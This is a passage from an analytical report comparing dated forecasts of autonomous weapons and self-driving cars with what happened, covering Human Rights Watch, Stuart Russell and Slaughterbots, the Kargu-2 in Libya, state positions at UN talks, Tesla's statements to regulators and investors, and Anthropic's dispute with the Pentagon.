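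In September 2026, McAuliffe judged that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of them was plausible within the next few years. This suggests that there were not yet hundreds in use, or at least that she knew of no good evidence that there were. She has no obvious reason to understate how common they are, since she worries that they will displace human decisions about whom to attack.

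| Kind of drone | Who chooses the target | Evidence of use in Ukraine | Who supplied it | What outsiders can't verify | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by a person until impact | Person | As many as 10,000 a month by about 2023 | Outside observers | The share that people now fly entirely by hand | Use at scale |
| Terminal guidance | Usually a person | Dozens of systems by October 2024; plan for 33,000 kits in 2025 | Ukrainian deputy minister; Auterion | How many kits reached the front, and how often they hit | First real use, probably use at scale |
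| Finds and chooses targets | Software | Small-scale attacks by October 2023; V2U by June 2025 | Saker; Ukrainian military intelligence | Whether a person chose the target in any given attack | First real use, if the claims are true |

The bottom row covers only drones that use cameras to pick out vehicles or people. It excludes older weapons such as the Phalanx and the Harpy, which select simpler targets.

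### Where each promise stood at its deadline

| Promise | Deadline | What existed by then | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of US deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | Prototypes | Demonstration |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Bomb-disposal robots, but no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service | Demonstration at most |
| US unmanned aircraft start to take over fighters' work | 2020–25 | Prototypes in flight tests | Demonstration |
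| 30% of Russian combat power or equipment robotic | 2025 | Drones doing most of the firing; hundreds or thousands of ground robots | Use at scale in the air, first real use on the ground |
| Thousands of US attritable autonomous systems | August 2025 | Probably hundreds | First real use |

Four of the five promises were too early, and the fifth was too early under one of its two wordings. Like the carmakers' forecasts, these are well-known cases, so the table can't show how often defence officials are wrong.

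The American programs mostly produced working machines but failed to field them in the large numbers promised. Engineers had flown an unmanned bomber by 2004, and Switchblades were already in use in Ukraine when Hicks spoke. The forecasters seem to have judged what the machines could do better than they judged whether institutions would buy them. In Ukraine, an army that was losing soldiers every day bought whatever worked in large numbers and improved it afterwards. A forecast made in 2020 from the Pentagon's record alone would probably have dated mass drone warfare much too late.

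None of the five promises gave a date for weapons that choose their own targets. Congress and the Russian planners explicitly accepted remote control, and most of Replicator's known machines were reconnaissance systems or weapons controlled by an operator. The official record is therefore good evidence that governments overstated how soon they would have large unmanned forces, but it contains almost no dated forecasts of the weapons that campaigners want to ban.

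## What did campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons forecast?

Unlike governments, campaigners for a ban gave dates for weapons that choose their own targets, ranging from 18 months to 30 years away. The most distant date came from Human Rights Watch, which was leading the campaign and had an obvious reason to prefer a nearer one.

### From 30 years to 18 months

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Its report, *Losing Humanity*, said that no such weapons existed yet, but that some military and robotics experts thought they could be developed within 20 to 30 years.

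Later in the same document, Human Rights Watch mentions that Britain's Ministry of Defence had given a nearer date, saying in 2011 that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. Unlike the Center for Global Policy Solutions when it wrote about driving jobs, Human Rights Watch put the more distant date in its summary. It still tried to convey urgency, writing that several countries, above all the United States, were "coming close" to having the technology.

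Human Rights Watch had to exclude the Phalanx gun to say that no autonomous weapon existed and to keep its proposed ban pre-emptive, so it called the gun "automatic". It borrowed the distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who defines an automatic machine as one that carries out a programmed sequence in a structured setting, and an autonomous machine as one that copes with open and unstructured surroundings. The distinction is defensible, since a missile over the sea is much easier to identify than a fighter in a street.

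Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the estimate of 20 to 30 years was far too long. Diplomats had invited him to UN talks in Geneva in April 2015 to assess whether the weapons were feasible. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell recalls that his robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops", and that Britain's defence ministry considered some degree of autonomy "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. He could not understand why Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners insisted that the weapons were decades away.

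Russell wrote this seven years later, and nobody can check what his colleagues said. The part about the ministry has earlier support in the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), which gives the ministry's view as "probably feasible now" for some aerial and naval scenarios.

Russell argued in 2015 that all the parts of an autonomous weapon already existed. He pointed to quadcopters from 3 centimetres to a metre in size, self-driving car software that could track people and vehicles, video game programs that made tactical decisions, and remotely piloted drones that carried guns and guided missiles. That puts autonomous weapons at the first stage of feasibility.

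Three months after the Geneva talks, Russell and thousands of other researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). It says that deployment is "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades", and gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. A copy of the letter from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among more than 20,000 signatories. The other signatories included Elon Musk, who supported autonomous cars.

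Russell continued to give short estimates. A BuzzFeed feature excerpted in *Autonomous weapons are not just science fiction* (2017) quotes him describing trucks carrying millions of one-inch killer quadcopters, which "could be here in two to three years". Scientists for Global Responsibility (2019) quote him as saying a working system could be fielded in large numbers in 18 months to two years.

The table scores these statements against two events, first real use and use at scale. It dates first real use to October 2023, when Saker made its claim about autonomous attacks in Ukraine. As far as outsiders can tell, use at scale had not happened by December 2026. Minimum errors are rounded in the same way as those for the carmakers.

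| Forecast | Latest date it allows | Error in years, first real use | Error in years, use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Human Rights Watch, 2012: 20 to 30 years | 2032 to 2042 | −9 to −19 | Not yet due |
| Russell's colleagues, 2015: 18 months at most | October 2016 | +7 | At least +10 |
| Open letter, 2015: years, not decades | July 2025, if it means under ten years | On time | At least +1 |
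| Russell, 2017: two to three years | 2020 | +3 | At least +5.5 |
| Russell, 2019: 18 months to two years, in large numbers | 2021 | Not what he forecast | At least +4.5 |

The open letter's forecast was the most accurate, partly because "years, not decades" covers such a long period. The letter also predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists through the black market, but it gave no date, so nobody can score that prediction.

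If Saker told the truth, Human Rights Watch overestimated how long the weapons would take to arrive. Its forecast is literally defensible, since 2023 is "within" 30 years of 2012, but few people who hear "20 to 30 years" expect the weapons in eleven. The error counts against the claim that opponents always say "soon". Human Rights Watch later changed its tone. Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it’s time to worry* quotes Mary Wareham, its advocacy director and the head of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as saying that conventional weapons with autonomy were "beginning to sneak in".

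Russell's statements, which always put the weapons about two years away, can be read charitably as mostly estimating how long the engineering would take once somebody paid for it. All of them contain the word "could" or "feasible". An estimate like that needn't shrink as the years pass if nobody has funded the work, even though repeating it looks like a forecast that keeps slipping.

He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a good team would need a few months to build a quadcopter that could fly into a building and find a particular person by recognizing their face. He guessed that a miniature, armed, mass-produced version would take less than two years if a government ran a wartime crash project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

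The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of Russell's guess, though a loose one, because neither army has put anything like the atomic bomb project's resources into autonomous drones. Russell was talking about mass production, which more than four years of war have not clearly brought about. Saker made its claim 20 months after Russia's full-scale invasion, which would fit his guess only if he had meant a working weapon. The diplomats who heard "18 months" in 2015 may not have noticed that the estimate depended on somebody deciding to start the work.

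### *Slaughterbots*

After the Geneva talks, Russell decided that campaigners needed more than slides, and later wrote a one-page outline for a film. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that hosted the open letter, paid for the film, *Slaughterbots*. It runs for under eight minutes and premiered at the UN talks in November 2017. In it, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face, dodges obstacles and blasts open a mannequin's skull. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students.

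The drone in the film was computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. Slashdot's *Musk-Backed 'Slaughterbots' Video Will Warn the UN About Killer Microdrones* quotes Russell as saying that the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies we already have". At the same meeting, the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, an estimate close to the one Human Rights Watch had reported in 2012.

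Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, was the film's best-known critic. He had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, so he had a stake in the view that existing policy was adequate. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction".

He did not mean that the drone was impossible. As quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he thought that the plot needed four further assumptions:

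- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- there is no effective defence against them;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre judged these "questionable, at best". The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and he thought that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He conceded that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that no government could prevent it. This also counted against the film's remedy, since a treaty between states would not end the sale of hobby drones.

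Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute replied within weeks. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that states may well have an incentive to build huge drone forces, that defence is hard, and that terrorists could acquire enough drones for a coordinated attack. They also said that larger drones would overcome the short range of a tiny battery by carrying the small ones and releasing them at the last moment.

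Russell told Crowder that treaties don't have to stop everybody. He said that anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons, but the convention against them has kept large quantities off the market. On this view, a ban on autonomous weapons could work even if a few terrorists built their own, because its purpose would be to prevent factory production.

Scharre closed the exchange in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) by writing that people who "agree on what is technologically feasible" can still disagree about what will follow, because that depends on politics and on how institutions react. He expected non-state groups to carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and cited a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. But he thought it unlikely that such attacks would ever amount to the use of weapons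 of mass destruction.

#### Which premises have held up?

The film was right that states would build small lethal drones in huge numbers. Ukraine aimed to produce 4.5 million drones in 2025, and Russia was reportedly planning 3 to 4 million, according to European Security & Defence. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects output to accelerate. But people fly most of these drones, which are much bigger than the film's and mainly attack soldiers and equipment. No government is known to have mass-produced a palm-sized drone that uses facial recognition to target and kill civilians.

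Russell told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, but that tens of thousands would be too many for them and would require autonomy. That is true if all the drones attack at once, but armies have found that it is not true of a long war, because one pilot can fly a new drone every hour or two. If each pilot flies five a day, about 2,500 pilots could use up 4.5 million drones in a year. Jamming, which hardly featured in the film's argument, was the main reason the two armies moved towards autonomy.

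The drone seems physically possible. In *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer*, Russell (2019) told the Dutch parliament that the Swiss defence department had built a prototype based on the film and confirmed that a device of that size could kill. This supports the film's depiction of the explosive charge, but not of the software.

Neither side was quite right about defences. Russell said in 2017 that he knew of no effective countermeasures. Since then armies have jammed, netted and shot down small drones in large numbers, and sent other drones to ram them. But drones still reportedly cause about two-thirds of the casualties in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chicken wire can defeat them. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes the contest better, adding that every countermeasure is beatable too. For example, jammers can't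 stop fibre-optic drones, so Ukrainians have tested a motor that spins a long strand of razor wire to cut the fibres. Soldiers at the front at least expect an attack, whereas a university campus would have no nets or jammers.

Terrorists can now afford such weapons more easily. *Drones* (2024), a retrospective blog post on the film, estimates that the cost of a precision strike has fallen by a factor of ten to a hundred, so individuals can now afford one. It concludes that the war in Ukraine has not yet produced slaughterbots but has taken "giant steps toward them". In July 2025 CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal on terrorism, still described extremists' use of Ukrainian-style drones mainly as a potential threat. No group is known to have carried out a massacre like those in the film.

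Scharre's forecast has therefore been more accurate than the film's scenario so far, although neither gave a date. Russell could fairly reply that the film was a warning about what would happen without a treaty, and that nine years is not long.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first real use of an autonomous weapon may have been as early as March 2020, with a Turkish drone called the Kargu-2. It is a quadcopter about as wide as a dinner plate that dives at its target and explodes. Turkey supplied some to Libya's UN-recognised government, which was then driving Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli in the country's civil war.

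A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described that retreat in its final report. In a passage that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

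The first sentence contains an "or", so ordinary remotely piloted aircraft might have made some or all of the attacks. The second describes what the Kargu-2s could do without a link, but leaves open whether anyone cut the link. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. Its evidence was also weak. The French site Theatrum Belli notes that the experts worked mostly at a distance, because of the war and Covid, and relied on witnesses and social media. It is hard to see how they could have known that nobody was controlling the drones without equipment to intercept the radio signals.

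Journalists found the UN report in late May 2021. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* hedged its headline, as did most of the coverage. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) went further by mentioning a killing in its headline, though the article acknowledged that the report did not establish one. Both articles drew on either drone warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn's reading of the report or the same passage he had used.

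For an article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, James Vincent asked experts what the passage meant. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" autonomous attacks. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, said the Kargu-2 could be used that way but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which made it even harder to tell what caused any casualties.

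Campaigners were less careful. Russell wrote in 2022 that Kargus had "autonomously" hunted down retreating fighters, adding that word to the UN's sentence and dropping the "or". He concluded that fully autonomous weapons were "a reality". The Future of Life Institute had begun to talk of deployment even before the UN report was published, in *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). By saying that the weapons are already in use, campaigners give up the case for a pre-emptive ban but can answer diplomats who call the subject science fiction.

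What the maker, the Turkish state-owned company STM, has said about the drone depends on when one asks.

- **September 2019:** STM's general director, Murat Ikinci, said that every Kargu in a squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition, according to Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019).
- **June 2020:** STM's *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (2020) advertised "advanced machine vision" and promised full swarming in about 12 to 18 months.
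- **June 2021:** After the headlines, Ikinci's successor, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked by itself. EurAsian Times relays his statement that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack, that autonomy serves for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart, and that "we are not there yet".
- **2025:** Güleryüz called a new version of the Kargu, which homes in on radio signals, "a fully autonomous, smart electronic warfare solution", in a press release from STM.

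STM claimed more when it was selling drones and less when it was accused of a new kind of killing, which looks like good evidence for the hypothesis that speakers adjust to their audience. But the statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a drone can recognise faces and still need a person to approve an attack, and the product could have improved in four years. The 2025 version is also more like the Harpy, which has attacked radars by itself for decades, than like a drone that hunts people.

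STM's promise about swarms is easier to score. Its deadline was December 2021 at the latest. STM (2025) revealed what it called its swarm capabilities in a video of six Kargus that detect a vehicle and a group of people and divide the targets among themselves. If that was the product promised in 2020, it was at least three years late.

The maker's descriptions don't establish what happened in Libya. According to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, it is "impossible to say" whether the attack crossed the threshold, and an arms company's boasts about AI are no more credible than a guilty party's denials. If the Kargu-2s did choose their targets, the dates forecast by Human Rights Watch's experts were 13 to 23 years too late, and the open letter's forecast came true in under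 five years.

### Can a weapon be both imminent and incompetent?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2024 that critics of autonomous weapons both exaggerate and play down what the weapons can do. In *Slaughterbots*, for example, a drone can pick out one face and kill only that person. In *Losing Humanity*, a robot can't tell a frightened civilian from a threatening soldier, because that would require understanding the person's intentions.

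The two claims that campaigners most often combine are that autonomous weapons will come soon and that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. These claims are compatible, since only the first is a forecast. Armies have often fielded weapons that worked badly, and UNIDIR expects the first users of autonomous weapons to be those least worried about harming bystanders.

Poor performance can even bring the date nearer, because a weapon that doesn't have to be careful is easier to build. Russell made this point in comparing weapons with self-driving cars. A car can hardly be allowed a mistake, he wrote, but a weapon that works 80% of the time meets military standards, and an army that wants better can send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

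1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Sending three weapons instead of one increases the risk to civilians. If each weapon also has a 10% chance of attacking a bystander by mistake, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An army can therefore make an unreliable weapon militarily useful by sending more of them, but this puts everyone else in more danger.

At the 2015 talks, Russell called machines' recognition of faces and gaits superhuman, but said that they could not yet distinguish combatants from civilians. These claims are consistent because they concern different tasks. Recognising a face involves comparing it with a photograph, while recognising a combatant may depend on judging whether a man with a rifle is about to shoot or surrender.

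Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "would be incapable" of meeting the legal standards. This forecast covers all future machines but rests on what AI could do in 2012. It would have been much safer to claim that machines could not yet meet the standards. Russell told the Dutch parliament in 2019 that distinguishing civilians was "probably feasible in most situations", though he thought that AI still couldn't judge whether an attack was necessary or proportionate. In an interview with Zeta Alpha, he recalled that his reaction to the campaign's original argument was "I bet you we can solve that problem." He came to see the emphasis on accidental targeting as a "strategic mistake", because a weapon that accurately kills everyone it is sent to kill would be worse.

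Some critics avoid the question of performance altogether. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller complains that his opponents don't make clear whether they reject any comparison between humans and machines or merely expect machines to perform worse. He finds both positions in the work of Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic. The complaint is fair, because only someone who holds the second position has to change their mind if the machines improve. But a critic may have reasons of both kinds. No date or test result could refute Renic's (2025) reply that the weapons deserve scrutiny for changing the role of human decision-makers, even if machines don't decide as people do.

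Wood's charge applies better to the campaign as a whole than to its leading advocates. In 2012, Human Rights Watch thought autonomous weapons were a long way off and would work poorly, while Russell thought they would arrive soon and work well. Each view is consistent, and the confusion comes from hearing both from the same coalition.

These two cases also fit the hypothesis that opponents' errors depend on what they fear. Human Rights Watch feared that the weapons would fail and kill civilians by mistake, and it relayed a date that was probably too late. Russell feared that the weapons would work well, and most of his dates were too early unless one allows for the conditions attached. But these are only two speakers, and a simpler explanation doesn't involve tactics. People who think AI is weak will expect it to arrive late and make mistakes, while people who think it is strong will expect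 it early and worry about how well it works.

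## When do governments and makers say the technology is further off?

Supporters of an autonomous technology sometimes have a reason to say it is far off, because lawmakers are less likely to regulate a machine they don't expect to see. At the UN, governments that opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons said the weapons were decades away or might never exist. In the same month that Elon Musk promised the public a car that wouldn't need a driver, Tesla told California's regulators that its software would continue to need one.

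These cases show that supporters do not always overstate how close the technology is. They fit better with the hypothesis that speakers adjust their forecasts to their audience, though only Tesla's case comes close to testing this directly.

### Weapons that "do not and may never" exist

According to Russell, the Russian ambassador responded to *Slaughterbots* in 2017 by saying that such weapons were at least 25 or 30 years away, which means 2042 at the earliest. Diplomats who believed him could wait ten years before starting on a treaty and still finish in time. Russell says the Russian and American governments' position is simply that a ban is unnecessary.

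If Saker's drones attacked without human involvement by October 2023, the Russian forecast put the technology 19 to 24 years too late. That error is much larger than the known errors of the carmakers, whose forecasts were too early. Less than eight years after the ambassador spoke, Russia itself had a drone that could choose targets, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

He may still have been sincere, since Human Rights Watch had reported a similar range while calling for a ban. He may also have meant only the film's palm-sized assassins, in which case the date he forecast is still 16 years away. The only source for the remark is a witness who campaigns for a ban.

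Britain gave no date, arguing at the 2015 talks that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist, according to CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015). This is easy to defend under the British definition, which requires a machine to understand higher-level intent. Anyone who accepts that definition will conclude that there is nothing to regulate yet, and may never be. The claim is also safer than Russia's, because no event can prove "may never" wrong.

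Other British statements, such as the defence ministry's "probably achievable now", made the weapons sound much closer. Russell reports that British and American delegations in Geneva argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to civilians by identifying targets faster and more accurately. These statements are compatible with Britain's claims that the weapons don't exist and may never exist only if Britain uses "autonomous" more loosely when describing their benefits.

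Russell suspected that both countries wanted to stay ahead of enemies who might develop AI weapons, a motive that makes sense only if they expected the weapons to work. A more innocent explanation for the British definition is that military planners may want to distinguish a missile that homes in on a radar from a machine that understands a commander's purpose, whether or not anyone is proposing a treaty.

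Germany's definition was even stricter. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks, quoted by Bareis and Bächle, called the ability "to learn and develop self-awareness" an "indispensable attribute" of an autonomous weapon. No existing weapon is known to be self-aware, and scientists have no agreed test for self-awareness. A drone could hunt for hours without a radio link, choose a person and kill them, and still not be autonomous by this standard. Bareis and Bächle complain that governments and armed forces often reinterpret the term to suit their purposes, until it has little practical use.

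Germany's gain from this is harder to identify. A definition that no weapon meets makes rules look premature, but it also lets a government outlaw self-aware weapons without giving up anything it owns. Germany may also have meant the definition sincerely, because "autonomy" suggests self-government to many people, and engineers often associate it with the ability to learn.

Disagreement over definitions can delay regulation even if nobody intends it to. CNAS thought that states had to agree on what an autonomous weapon was before they could do much else, and some participants in the 2015 talks already counted existing systems as autonomous weapons.

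### What Tesla told California

At an award ceremony in December 2020, Musk said he was "extremely confident of achieving full autonomy" and releasing it to Tesla's customers the next year. He nodded when the moderator asked if he meant Level 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. In January 2021 he told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. NBC Bay Area reported both statements.

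That winter Tesla was also writing to California's Department of Motor Vehicles about City Streets, a feature it was testing that steered the car on ordinary roads. In November it told the department that the software could not recognise or respond to things such as construction zones, emergency vehicles, road debris and bad weather, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

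In December, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams wrote that the company did not expect changes to City Streets that would make the system responsible for all of the driving. The final release would therefore "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, which a driver has to supervise. The letter appears in Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*.

In a call on March 9, 2021, California DMV staff asked CJ Moore, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, about Musk's talk of reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. An official's memo of the call, released by the California DMV (2021), records the answer: "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Tesla said Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and couldn't say whether those rates would be fast enough to reach Level 5 by then.

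The memo also says that Tesla's software would need to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach the higher levels. According to the memo, the pilot cars had driven about 153,000 miles in total. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, a company needs about three million miles without an intervention to show that interventions happen less than once per million miles. That is about 20 times the pilot's mileage, so even a pilot with no interventions could not have shown that the software met that standard.

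Tesla benefited from the Level 2 label. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a ‘failure’ — but not fraud* (2022), a company with a Level 2 system doesn't have to report crashes to the DMV, whereas a company testing autonomous cars must report them and use trained test drivers. At the time of the March call, 71 of the 824 cars in Tesla's pilot belonged to people who didn't work for the company, and Tesla was about to add hundreds more.

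Makers assign their own levels, so the level of Tesla's City Streets depended on what the company planned for it. It was arguably a Level 5 system under test if it was a prototype of the car Musk had promised, but Level 2 if Tesla intended it only to assist a driver.

Electrek saw no contradiction between the letters and Musk's promises. Williams had also mentioned "true autonomous features" that would come later, and Tesla could add one to the package whenever it was ready. In Electrek's view, Tesla was trying to avoid regulation and had chosen confusing names. This is possible, but City Streets was the last upcoming feature listed in Tesla's Full Self-Driving package, and Musk had promised full autonomy within about a year. If Tesla expected to meet that deadline, it would have needed California's permission soon. In a later lawsuit, a customer presented evidence that Tesla had still not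 applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in the state.

Tesla is the best example so far of a maker adjusting its message to its audience. Nobody needs to have lied, since Musk may have believed his dates while his engineers and lawyers doubted them. The company still benefited from both messages, because Musk spoke to customers and investors while the engineers and lawyers spoke to regulators. This worked best while the letters to regulators were private, before Plainsite, a publisher of legal documents, obtained them through public records requests and released them.

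### Missed dates become aspirations

Tesla gave yet another description of Musk's promises when customers sued over them. In 2022 they claimed that the company had misled them into thinking full autonomy was imminent. Its lawyers replied that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", the Los Angeles Times reported.

Some of these goals were near-term when Musk announced them. In October 2016 he said he felt "pretty good" about managing the coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017, according to *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Thomas LoSavio, a customer who says he relied on statements like this, paid $3,000 for the Full Self-Driving package in early 2017.

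The lawyers also pointed out that Musk had often said regulators would have to approve the technology. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told the Los Angeles Times that Tesla needed no federal approval. It needed approval from California and a few other states but had not asked for it.

In 2024, a judge dismissed a separate case brought by investors. As quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*, the judge found Tesla's talk of releasing the technology "aspirationally by the end of the year" too vague for an investor to rely on, the kind of talk lawyers call puffery.

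The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), which contains the best reply to the charge that Tesla told regulators one thing and the public another. The court said that Tesla never told regulators Musk's timeline was impossible, and that its statements to them concerned only the City Streets feature. It also said that at least four of the eight disputed statements about dates were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk did not believe them.

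The ruling doesn't establish that Musk was sincere. The judges were deciding whether the investors' complaint, taken as true, gave strong grounds to infer fraud or extreme recklessness, and the case ended before a trial could test what he knew. They also gave Tesla credit for repeatedly warning investors that the technology might take longer than planned. Those warnings were accurate, but they meant investors, too, heard a confident date from Musk and a cautious message from the company.

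Court filings are weak evidence of what a company believes, because its lawyers choose the arguments most likely to win. Statements that cost the company money are better evidence. From October 2016, Tesla advertised that its new cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. Musk later admitted to investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in some cars whose owners had bought the self-driving package, and said this would be "painful and difficult".

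Tesla's legal record since then is mixed. In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that the company had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal (*Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). That order had not decided whether Tesla's statements were true.

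### A maker that calls its own product unready

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this, though such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

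Amodei's claim was about how the models performed at the time, and he did not forecast when they would be ready. It was weaker than the position of Human Rights Watch, which had doubted that any autonomous weapon could ever meet the legal standards. It also covered only frontier models such as Claude. A drone can pick out a vehicle with much simpler software, so autonomous weapons could spread even if he is right.

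The Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the limits. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

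The Pentagon then offered new contract language, but Anthropic said this made "virtually no progress" on keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the military personally. Michael's complaint was about who decides how the military uses a product, and it could be justified whether or not the models are reliable.

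Anthropic has a better claim to sincerity than Tesla or the governments, because its statement put government work at risk. Amodei repeated the reliability argument after the government had penalised the company, according to TechCentral.ie. In the same statement, he boasted that the military uses Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, so he wasn't playing down the product to one audience while praising it to another. Those claims are compatible, since an officer can check a plan before acting on it, but nobody can check a fully autonomous weapon's choice of target before it fires. The refusal may also have helped the company commercially, as Claude was becoming more popular with consumers, some of whom may have liked the company's caution.

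Roger Carr, chairman of the arms maker BAE Systems, had taken a firmer position at a World Economic Forum debate in 2016. Russell recounts that Carr called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate decisions to kill and pledged that his company would never allow it. That pledge would still bind BAE if the technology improved, whereas Anthropic's objection, which is about reliability, gets weaker as the models improve. Amodei named no error rate or test that would count as reliable enough, so outsiders can't tell when Anthropic ought to drop its objection.

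## Is advocacy to blame, or would neutral forecasters have erred as much?

Supporters of autonomous machines, and some opponents, gave dates that were too early, but that doesn't show that their interests caused the errors, because people with no stake may have been just as wrong. Testing this requires forecasts of the same event, made at about the same time, by people with and without a stake.

### The comparison test

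Suppose that in 2015 a maker forecasts a product for 2020, neutral forecasters expect it in 2025, and it arrives in 2026. The maker's error is +6 years and the neutral forecasters' is +1. The five-year difference may be due to the maker's interest in selling the product, or to the kind of person who becomes a maker. If the neutral forecasters had said 2021, their error would have been +5, and those causes would account for only one year of the maker's error.

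The arithmetic is:

maker's error = neutral forecasters' error + (neutral date − maker's date)

A researcher can measure the gap in brackets before the product arrives, because the gap doesn't depend on the arrival date. The arrival date shows whose forecast was closer. If the product had arrived in 2020, the maker would have been right, and the neutral forecasters who said 2025 would have been five years too late.

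Comparing makers' forecasts with neutral ones is misleading if the neutral forecasters take their dates from makers. If a publicity campaign persuades everybody to predict a date around 2021, the two groups' forecasts may differ by only a year, even if the makers' interest caused most of the error in both. The comparison is also misleading if the two groups are predicting different events, which is common with self-driving cars.

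### Carmakers and researchers

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues came closest to running this test for passenger cars in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*. They searched four databases for articles and reports published between 1990 and September 2022 and found 100 that gave a date for automated cars, but most had taken the date from another source. After tracing the dates back, they had 43 sources with original predictions, and they compared those predictions with company announcements and news reports.

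The median research forecast, excluding old plans for automated highways, was that self-driving cars would reach the market in about 6 years. The companies' median was 1.5 years shorter for private cars (4.5 years) and 2.5 years shorter for taxi and delivery services (3.5 years). No group's forecasts of mass deployment had come true.

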